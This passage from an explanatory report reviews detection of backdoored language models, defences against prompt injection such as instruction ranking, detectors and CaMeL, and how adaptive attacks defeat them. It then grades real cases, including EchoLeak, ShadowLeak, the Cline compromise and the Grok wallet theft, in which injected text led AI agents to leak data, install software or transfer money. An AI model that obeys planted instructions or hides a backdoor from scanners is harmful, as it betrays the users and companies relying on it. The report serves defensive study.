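Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as about 21%, which would make the scanner hard to use on a site that hosts thousands of models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that the scanner needs the model's files, so a company that only pays to send requests to a developer's servers can't use it. The scanner also works best on backdoors that produce a fixed output and may miss other kinds.

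The scanner's reliance on memorisation may be a bigger problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues worked with backdoors introduced by fine-tuning, and a model may memorise a few hundred documents much less well when they are scattered through a pre-training set. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the scanner's approach on a model they had backdoored by fine-tuning, and even there they found only weak evidence of memorised poison.

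Their alternative compares the suspect model with a public one they assume is clean. They train the public model to copy the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The researchers then run both models on a wider set of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations differ. Prompts on subjects close to the trigger also rank highly, which gives an auditor a clue about what to look for.

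The method scored between 0.40 and 0.91 for eight backdoored models, where 1 is a perfect ranking and a random order would have scored 0.17 to 0.31. It also found hidden behaviour unrelated to poisoning, such as political censorship. However, the wider set included a few groups of prompts that the researchers had deliberately chosen to be near the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts. That seems fair for a backdoor about a well-known subject, but less so for one triggered by a single supplier's letterhead.

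Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector but couldn't without weakening the backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that was much easier to evade, a program that reads a model's parameters without running the model. The program correctly named part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but in none of the 16 cases where the attacker adapted to it. The adaptation did not weaken the backdoor.

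Other detectors monitor a model while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that simple classifiers, trained on a model's activations, could detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Given one triggered and one normal case, the classifiers ranked the triggered case as more suspicious over 99% of the time, and they worked without information about the trigger. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) compares a model's answers with a normal baseline and reports 92.5% accuracy with no false alarms. Its claim that the method is ready for production is premature, because the paper leaves tests on more models, more kinds of backdoor and at least 1,000 responses to future work.

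Being able to detect a trigger doesn't necessarily make it possible to disable the backdoor. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), a team at the French research institute Inria studied harmless backdoors that made models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters switch language. The team split the models' activations into simpler components, called features, some of which separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. These features didn't always control the language switching, but turning off certain others suppressed it.

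Retraining is the usual remedy for backdoors, but the ordinary safety training in *Sleeper Agents* did not reliably remove them. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a more specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, which removed backdoors more effectively in the models tested, also without knowledge of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that retraining methods are expensive and often need adjustment for each model, which makes them impractical for checking many models.

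### Teaching models to ignore injected instructions

Many defences against prompt injection are meant to make the model treat untrusted text as information, not instructions. The model's developer can train it to rank instructions by source, using examples in which a document contains an instruction and the correct response is to ignore it. Application builders usually can't retrain the model, but they can mark or encode the untrusted text so that it stands out, or repeat the user's request after it.

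A detector is a separate, usually smaller model that reads incoming text and blocks anything that looks like an attack. Some detectors also rely on a test hidden from the attacker. For example, MELON runs the main model a second time with the same document but without the user's request. If the model still tries to take the same actions, the instruction probably came from the document.

Most of the original evaluations of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve of the defences with adaptive attacks. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used three kinds of automated search that improved attacks by trial and error. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers. They assumed that the attacker had a great deal of computing power and checked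 every successful attack by hand.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks or encodes untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model in a similar way, including for agents | 96% |
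| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detect attacks with a separate model | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Detects attacks with a separate model | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input distracts a model from a dummy task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the defence |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt against jailbreaks | 96% to 98% |
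| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |

The fixed attacks in the *AgentDojo* benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against Meta SecAlign. On a selected set of scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69%, and at least one human attacker succeeded in every scenario.

The table can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested each one on the benchmarks that suited it. A rate of 95% means that an attacker who could keep trying, and could often see how close each attempt came, eventually succeeded in 95% of cases. It doesn't mean that 95 out of 100 hostile emails would work. The search attacks on detectors, for instance, received the detector's confidence score after every attempt, but the hotel would get no such feedback from the expense assistant.

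Defenders can reasonably object that few real attackers have these advantages. Anthropic makes a similar point about its own stress test with the stronger Shade attacker. Nasr and colleagues reply that computer security normally assumes an attacker who knows the defence, and that a defence isn't secure if an attacker can defeat it with a day on a rented cluster of processors. Their argument matters more to a company whose assistant is a standard product, because a fraudster can buy the same product and practise on it in private, with feedback they couldn't get from the company's own mailbox.

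Anthropic's later results suggest that a detector can still help against a strong attacker. Its probes cut the stronger Shade attacker's success rate by more than three quarters for both Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in most of the Fable 5.1 scenarios. The probes therefore mainly forced the attacker to make more attempts, which is useful if somebody is monitoring for those attempts.

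Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors stop some unsophisticated attacks, but they found that detectors produced more false alarms than the other defences. A false alarm matters more here than in a filter for pre-training data. Suppose the assistant receives 10,000 emails a month, ten of them hostile, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of honest mail. Someone would have to check about 100 honest emails each month to catch at most ten attacks. A more sensitive detector would flag more honest mail, since many of the successful attacks looked like routine business text.

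### Limiting what injected text can do

None of the twelve defences restricted what a system could do after an attack had fooled its model. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an attack may fool the model, and argues that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six designs that apply this principle to different degrees. The examples below adapt them to the expense assistant.

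| Design | How the assistant would work | What hostile text could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns an employee's request into one of a few fixed actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in a document |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its actions before it opens any mail | Change the content of a planned message |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each file and may only answer whether it is an invoice | Get its own file wrongly classified |
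| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads the mail but has no tools | Supply false details, such as a wrong amount |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program for the whole task, which then runs on the mail | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the employee's request from the context before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the deletion |

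Context minimisation is the only one of the six aimed mainly at direct injection. The others mostly protect against documents and messages from outsiders.

All six designs work by giving up flexibility. Under the planned designs, an employee could ask the assistant to list this week's unpaid claims but could not tell it to do whatever a supplier's email requests. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models. They also discuss asking a person to confirm each sensitive action. This ought to work, but it slows the assistant down, and tired or overloaded people approve actions they shouldn't.

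CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the best-known system of the "code, then execute" kind. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where every value came from, and checks each action against the operator's rules. For example, a rule could forbid sending private data to anyone without permission to read it. Five of the researchers behind CaMeL also worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*, which did not test CaMeL.

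Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL in systems where a coordinating agent passes work to more specialised ones. They adapted *AgentDojo* to this arrangement and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. Success rates were as follows:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL adapted for several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
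| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The few attacks that got past CaMeL all exploited the handover between agents, where text that one agent had treated as untrusted reached another as part of a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that protecting each agent separately can't rule this out in general. Their adapted version of CaMeL sends instructions and untrusted values through separate channels, and none of the attacks succeeded against it.

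A test without attacks measured CaMeL's effect on the same models' performance on 112 professional tasks from another benchmark. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the two strongest models. The version for several agents lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. This is partly because the privileged model has to write its program before it sees any results, so it can't adjust to what it finds. Someone also has to describe the format of every tool's results in advance.

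CaMeL looks hard to justify for the strongest models. With GPT-5.5, it would have reduced the number of completed tasks without stopping any attacks, since none succeeded even without it. But the attacks came from a fixed benchmark, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the zero success rate may reflect the choice of attacks rather than real immunity. CaMeL's main advantage is that its protection for a single agent's choice of actions doesn't depend on how clever the attack is. Whether that justifies a 13-point drop in task completion depends on what the agent can do. It may for an assistant that pays invoices, but probably doesn't for one that only summarises travel guides.

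The guarantee doesn't cover false data, such as a fraudster's account number on an invoice. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any rules about data, so their results cover only which actions an agent takes. To stop a payment to the fraudster, a company would have to write a rule, such as one allowing payments only to accounts in its supplier register.

### Recovering from an attack

Deleting a planted document from the policy library doesn't reverse what the assistant has already done. A payment needs a separate remedy, such as a call to the bank. The company also has to find the notes the assistant saved after reading the document, which is much easier with provenance records. A backdoor scanner doesn't help because, as *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out, scanning a model doesn't cover the memory outside it.

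The company has the hostile document, so it can then give it to a test copy of the assistant to check whether a new defence works.

Recovery from poisoning begins with a search for the cause. Vassilev and colleagues describe poison forensics, which traces a model's misbehaviour back to the training examples responsible. This requires the training data, which the company has for its own past cases but not for the model it bought. If the hotel's letters are the cause, the company can fine-tune again without them, provided it kept an unmodified copy of the bought model.

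This repair is harder to check. A repaired model and one with an intact backdoor look the same on ordinary claims, so the company may not be able to tell them apart unless someone has found the trigger. The company may also have to review every claim the assistant approved while the poisoned model was in use, and no single document will show which ones the attack affected.

### Which defences help against both attacks

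| Defence | Against data poisoning | Against prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Published hashes | Catch files that changed after listing | Can catch later changes to an approved document or tool description |
| Provenance records | Help trace poisoned examples | Help trace planted documents and notes |
| Filters for training data | Remove some poison | No effect, unless planted text later enters the training data |
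| Backdoor scanners | Find some backdoors | No effect |
| Instruction ranking and marked text | Little effect, since a trigger need not be an instruction | Stop many known attacks |
| Injection detectors | Little effect, for the same reason | Stop many known attacks |
| Limits on actions | Reduce the harm | Reduce the harm |

*SilentCall* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that an injection detector also protects against backdoors. It studies agents with a backdoor triggered by an ordinary detail in the context, and points out that a filter can't remove this detail without identifying it as the trigger. The user receives the same reply whether or not the backdoor is active, so checking replies doesn't help either. *SilentCall* also cites an experiment by Zhang and Pei in which two guardrail products failed to stop a backdoored agent from leaking users' data.

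Limits on actions are the main defence that works after either attack has succeeded. In discussing poisoned models, Vassilev and colleagues recommend treating a model as an untrusted component, and they give much the same advice about injection. But these limits do not always protect equally well against both attacks. CaMeL relies on its privileged model to write a program that does only what the user asked. That model would never see a trigger on a hotel's invoice, but it does read users' requests, and Hu and colleagues found that ordinary text in those can act as a trigger. A poisoned privileged model could then write a harmful program without reading any outsider's text. The rule about the supplier register would still block a payment to an unknown account, because ordinary software enforces it.

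## Attacks recorded on deployed systems

Laboratory tests show what attackers could do to a model, but not whether anybody has done it to a system in ordinary use. The public evidence on that ranges from demonstrations by security researchers to a theft of a known amount, so it helps to sort the cases into four grades:

- Fixed flaw: researchers made an attack work on a real product and told the vendor, which repaired it. There is no sign that anyone else used it.
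- Attempt: someone planted hostile text or data in the wild, but there is no good evidence that it worked.
- Working attack: a deployed system did what the attacker wanted.
- Confirmed harm: somebody lost money, data or the use of a service.

The grades rank cases by the strength of the evidence and don't measure how dangerous each one was. A flaw that researchers found before attackers did could have caused far more harm than an attack in which someone stole a little money.

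### Poisoning of systems that kept learning

Vassilev and colleagues list three real cases of data poisoning, none of which involves a modern large language model.

The best-known attack was on Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay soon began posting abuse, and Microsoft took it down in less than a day. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the abuse to poisoning, since Tay updated itself in real time from its conversations with users.

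That explanation is open to doubt. Some of Tay's worst posts came from users asking it to repeat their words. Tay could do this without learning anything, so those posts were closer to direct prompt injection than to poisoning. Other offensive posts were Tay's own replies and may have reflected what it had learned. Microsoft said a coordinated attack had exploited a weakness in Tay, but it never published a technical account that would separate the two causes, so it's unclear how much of the harm came from poisoning.

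In the second case, at about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails in several large efforts to mistrain Gmail's spam filter so that it would let other malicious mail through. Vassilev and colleagues describe the attackers' goal but don't report how far they succeeded, so this can only be called an attempt.

The third is VirusTotal, a service where security companies share suspicious files. Someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one family of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). According to MITRE's record of the case, some security products then began to classify files as that ransomware even though most of those files would not run. The attack worked, but the record doesn't establish who did it or what they gained.

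All three systems kept learning after release, and the attackers relied on this. They needed no special access, since anyone could talk to Tay, send mail to a Gmail address or upload a file. The services therefore gave strangers some control over training, the requirement that Vassilev and colleagues say makes poisoning difficult to mount in the real world.

Unlike pre-training, continuous learning also gives attackers quick feedback. A spammer can open a Gmail account and see whether test messages reach the inbox. The expense assistant would become more like Gmail's filter if the company retrained it weekly on new mail.

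### Propaganda sites and Poison Fountain

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in early 2024. The sites seem to attract few human readers. In 2025 the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, suggested that the sites might be intended mainly for the crawlers that collect text for AI models, and called this "LLM grooming".

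In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested the idea by asking ten chatbots about false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time. NewsGuard sells its ratings to AI developers, so it has an interest in the result. Some of its questions were also leading, or written as if by someone who wanted to produce propaganda, which would raise the rate above what ordinary users would see.

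Maxim Alyukov and colleagues (2025) reached a very different conclusion in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* They tested four chatbots and found that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning that the source was disputed. They attribute the references more to a lack of reliable information than to the volume of material the network publishes. If hardly any reliable outlet has written about an obscure rumour, a search for it will return the sites that have.

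Neither study shows that the propaganda changed a model's parameters. A chatbot that links to a Pravda site probably found it through a web search, which means the false text was in the context and the model itself may not be poisoned. Asking the same model the same questions with search switched off would be a better test of poisoning. The campaign is real, but so far it counts only as an attempted attack on training data, and even the claim that it was aimed at chatbots is an inference.

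*Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes Poison Fountain, a project started in January 2026 whose members ask website owners to hide links to faulty data where AI developers' crawlers will find them. The data consist of code with logic errors and other bugs. On the project's website, the members call machine intelligence a threat to the human species and say they want to damage it. An anonymous source told *The Register* that the members work for major US AI companies.

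This project is attempted availability poisoning, and its prospects look poor. It is meant to make models worse in general, and that kind of damage depends on the poisoned share of the data, so the finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor doesn't help it. Bad code is already common on the web, and developers filter for quality. Publicly advertising the data also makes it easier to recognise. Landymore notes that nobody yet knew how many sites would take part, or whether AI companies could easily remove the material.

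There is no confirmed public case of outsiders using data poisoning to harm a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. This offers limited reassurance, because developers hold nearly all the evidence that could reveal such a case.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is the best-documented prompt injection flaw in a workplace product. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, documents and messages. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could send an employee one email and later receive confidential information from that employee's Copilot session.

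The attacker needed no account at the company and no access to Copilot. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that Copilot could read whatever the employee could read, so internal files were at risk as well as mail. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, but did have to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email. The attacker therefore could not choose when this happened and had only partial control over what leaked.

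Microsoft had given Copilot a classifier that looked for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a browser policy that blocked connections to unknown sites, but the attack got past all three. Nothing in Copilot's answer showed that an outside email had influenced it, so the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft privately in January. Some repairs followed in the spring, and Microsoft completed the fix on its own servers in May. The public learned of the flaw on June 11. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes Microsoft as saying the flaw "allows an unauthorized attacker to disclose information over a network", and adds that customers had nothing to install. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025)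 reports no evidence of malicious use.

Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 (critical) on the standard ten-point severity scale for software flaws, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that both records describe a leak over the network that requires no privileges and no action by the user.

EchoLeak's novelty is also disputed. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of a prompt injection weaponised to steal data from a production AI system. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, treats it as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. He thinks the danger arises whenever a system can access private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out. Willison seems closer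 to the truth on novelty, and "weaponised" is a strong word for a demonstration that harmed nobody. But EchoLeak did show that all three conditions existed in a product that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted by mid-2024.

The expense assistant has all three of Willison's ingredients. It can look up employees' claims, it reads letters from hotels, and it can answer mail. Reddy and Gujral mention that Microsoft reportedly added settings that stop Copilot from using outside communications in some contexts. Such a setting would remove the second ingredient, but an expense assistant that couldn't read invoices would be of little use.

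A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to a Gmail account. A hostile email could make the research agent look for sensitive information in the inbox and send it to an outside address. The researchers who found the flaw reported that the attack worked every time they tested it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that a company's own monitoring might have recorded nothing, because the stolen data was sent from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's computer.

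Researchers have found flaws in agent memory too. In 2024 Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, showed that a web page could plant a lasting instruction in ChatGPT's memory, after which the Mac app sent the user's later conversations to an outside server. OpenAI then blocked that route for sending data out. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak were also found by researchers who wanted them repaired, and both have been fixed.

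### Attempts on live websites and tools for sale

In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described companies that put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking a button opened the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in, which included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The researchers found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies. These are counts of attempts, because the researchers did not count how many assistants went on to give biased advice.

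This is almost exactly what the imaginary hotel wants, and the businesses that did it were ordinary companies, not criminal gangs. A button that plants a flattering note in an employee's AI assistant costs very little, and the company behind it might well regard it as marketing.

Other attempts are plainly fraudulent. In *Fooling AI Agents*, Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a web page that advertised military-style glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Hidden text on the page, which was first reported in December 2025, told any AI system that reviewed advertisements to approve it. Unit 42 calls this the first known malicious injection aimed at an AI advertisement reviewer, but says it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a reviewer in use.

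Unit 42 claims more broadly that attackers are "actively" weaponising indirect injection, which is true if that means they have put hostile instructions on live pages. Unit 42 lists 22 techniques and grades the attacks from low to critical by what the attacker wanted, so a crude instruction to delete a database counts as critical even if no agent would ever obey it.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises two campaigns against AI agents that the security company Zscaler reported in July 2026. One site imitated the documentation for programming software and contained instructions for coding agents to pay $3 in cryptocurrency for a licence key. The attackers also used it to try to cheat human programmers. The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained instructions for agents to treat it as the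 authoritative DeBank site. The attackers had pushed both sites up the search rankings so that agents were more likely to find them.

Zscaler tested its own agent on the sites with 26 different models, and four of them made the payment. Neither campaign has a named victim, but a victim might not notice a $3 payment.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes ten more attempts on live sites, which the security company Forcepoint collected in spring 2026. In one, the attacker asked for a secret access key. In another, the attacker gave instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment, which would work only if the agent had saved payment details and nobody checked its purchases.

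Criminals have also begun to sell tools for such attempts. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* (July 2026) describes advertisements on closed forums for programs that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing hidden instructions. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month. Calendar invitations are worrying because some calendars add them before the recipient accepts, and an assistant may then read them when it summarises the day.

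The programs are experimental, and Proofpoint doubts that an agent would even process the instruction that one of them placed in a PDF. An advertisement is also weaker evidence than an attempted attack, because it shows only that a seller expects customers. Proofpoint suggests that most criminals have had little reason to change their methods because deceiving people still works so well.

### Two attacks that worked

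Cline is a coding agent that programmers install on their computers. On February 17, 2026, someone used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of its command-line program. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) reports that the only change was a script that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. Cline's developers replaced the unauthorised version about eight hours later.

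The theft of the credential reportedly began with a prompt injection. According to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which relays an account from grith.ai's blog, the attacker put an instruction in the title of a problem report, and an AI system that sorted incoming reports followed it. The package was then downloaded about 4,000 times before Cline withdrew it. The number of affected computers may be lower, because one programmer or automated system can download a package several times.

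A researcher, Adnan Khan, had already found the weakness. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* says that Khan told Cline about it on January 1, and that the attacker came across Khan's demonstration before Khan had chosen to publish it. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Khan says the tests ran only on a copy of Cline's project. Cline would probably have prevented the attack if it had acted on the warning in time.

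Cline says that the package delivered no malicious code. Still, thousands of downloads came with an agent that nobody had asked for and that had full access to the computer. The attack worked and was serious, but none of these accounts records a loss of money or data.

OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) describes how, on May 4, 2026, a Morse code message on the social network X led two AI systems, the chatbot Grok and a trading bot called Bankrbot, to transfer 3 billion DRB tokens to an attacker. The tokens were worth between $150,000 and $200,000. The OECD's monitor labels its summary as AI-generated, but press reports in the AI Incident Database give the same outline.

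ThreatCluster's *Panewslab AI Exploit Drains $175K from Grok Wallet via Morse Code Injection* (2026) reports that the attacker returned 80% of the money after being identified. If so, about $35,000 of the $175,000 in its headline was not returned. ThreatCluster collects other outlets' news, so the repayment is less certain than the theft.

The attack is hard to classify as either kind of prompt injection, because the attacker wrote to Grok directly but the trading bot apparently received its order through Grok, a system it could reasonably trust. ThreatCluster also reports that the attacker had expanded the wallet's transfer rights beforehand, and limits on an agent's actions give very little protection if an outsider can loosen them.

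| Case | Type of attack | Grade | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Poisoning, or text repeated on request | Confirmed harm | Whether learning caused the posts |
| Gmail's spam filter | Poisoning | Attempt | Whether more spam got through |
| VirusTotal | Poisoning | Working attack | Who did it, and why |
| Pravda network | Poisoning, or false pages found by search | Attempt | Whether it targeted chatbots or changed any model |
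| Poison Fountain, 2026 | Poisoning | Attempt | How much of the data developers keep |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Indirect injection | Fixed flaw | Whether anyone used it before the repair |
| ShadowLeak | Indirect injection | Fixed flaw | The same |
| ChatGPT memory flaw, 2024 | Indirect injection into memory | Fixed flaw | The same |
| "Summarize with AI" buttons, 2026 | Injection into memory | Attempt | Whether assistants' advice changed |
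| Fake advertisement and Zscaler's two sites | Indirect injection | Attempt | Whether any agent in use obeyed |
| Criminal injection tools, 2026 | Indirect injection | Attempt at most | Whether buyers have used them |
| Cline, 2026 | Injection through a problem report | Working attack | What happened on the affected computers |
| Grok and Bankrbot, 2026 | Injection through a public message | Confirmed harm | How much money was lost for good |

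### How common injections are on the web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) gives the most careful count of prompt injections on web pages. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and found 27,860 matches. Many pages only discuss prompt injection, so they checked whether each match was meant for an AI system, and 12,075 passed.

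These were on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million. An agent that opened a thousand random pages a day would encounter one roughly every four months. But real agents don't browse at random, and Zscaler's cases show that attackers can make their pages easier to find.

Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 injections from two search engines for internet-connected machines, for a total of about 15,400. The researchers searched those engines specifically for injection phrases, so dividing the total by 1.2 billion would not give a meaningful rate. The injections are more useful for showing what people want them to do. One injection could have several purposes, so the numbers below add up to more than the total.

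| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems or fill their output with rubbish | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal secrets or a system prompt | 13 |

Most of these injections come from website owners who object to AI systems collecting their pages. Website owners wrote 78% of the injections, while only 1.4% came from users' comments. About half were in technical headers that accompany a page but never appear on screen, and many of those may not reach a model. In the researchers' tests, models rarely followed the injections. The highest rate was 8%, for smaller models given plain text.

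Theft accounts for fewer than one injection in a thousand. The hotel example would fall under promotion, a more common category that includes 502 demands for positive reviews.

In April 2026 Google published a scan of several monthly Common Crawl archives. Google searched them for known prompt-injection phrases, had its model Gemini judge the intent of each match, and then had people check the results. Most of the injections were pranks, search-engine marketing or attempts to keep AI systems away. The few that aimed to steal data or delete files looked like experiments by individual site owners, and none of the more advanced published methods appeared in significant numbers.

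Google found 32% more malicious injections in the February 2026 archive than in the November 2025 archive. It gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands, and two points in time are weak evidence of a trend.

Both scans look for stock phrases, so they find crude injections and miss carefully worded ones. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found try to replace the model's task outright, but this is partly because they chose search phrases to catch that kind. Neither scan would have found the EchoLeak email, which looked like ordinary business correspondence and was never on the web. Google also notes that Common Crawl leaves out most social media, and the message to Grok appeared on X.

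Email matters more than web pages to a company whose assistant reads its mailbox, but the public figures on attacks through email are poor. Proofpoint writes that it has yet to see hidden instructions in email used regularly or on a large scale. This observation is useful because Proofpoint sells email security and so has a commercial reason to report the opposite.

Commercial interest affects most of the other sources too. Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler and Forcepoint all sell protection against the attacks they describe, and Unit 42 lists its company's products in the summary of its findings. Google sells security services but also wants people to trust its AI products, so it has reasons both to stress the threat and to play it down. Khodayari and colleagues, who work mainly at universities and a public research centre, have no obvious product to promote. These interests don't make the vendors'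 reports of hostile pages false, but they do affect the wording, which includes "weaponised" much more often than "we found no victims".

### Why the record is uneven

The public record contains far more prompt injection than data poisoning, but injection attempts are easier to log than poisoned data is to trace, so the record doesn't show how much more common injection is. The poison forensics that Vassilev and colleagues describe can begin only after someone notices the model misbehaving. A backdoor goes unnoticed in testing if its trigger never appears in a test, and a slight bias toward one hotel chain may pass for an opinion the model learned from honest reviews.

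The poisoning attacks that people have noticed were conspicuous. Tay posted abusive messages in public, and the VirusTotal samples drew attention because so many similar files arrived. The list includes no quiet, targeted poisoning, either because it hasn't happened or because nobody has detected it.

Published reports overrepresent successful attacks. Researchers who break into a well-known product get a paper, a severity score and press coverage, while those who fail usually publish nothing. The record of fixed flaws therefore shows that many products were vulnerable at some point, but not what share of products are vulnerable or how hard the researchers had to work. It also overrepresents products from large companies, which run programmes to receive such reports, and may miss worse flaws in small firms' products because no one is looking for them.

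Companies have little reason to publicise their losses. A vendor that repairs a flaw on its own servers may not need its customers to do anything, and those customers usually can't search the vendor's records for earlier attacks. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the EchoLeak flaw. It was in the best position to know, but it also had the most to lose, and even Microsoft would have struggled to find an attack that hid its own traces. The flaw also stayed at least partly open for about four months after Aim Security reported it.

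The Grok theft became public easily because the attacker's message was on a social network and the transfer was on a blockchain, a ledger that anybody can read. If an injected email caused the expense assistant to pay a false invoice for the same amount, the only evidence would be in the company's mailbox and bank statements. The finance department might record the payment as ordinary invoice fraud and never learn that an AI system had read the email first.
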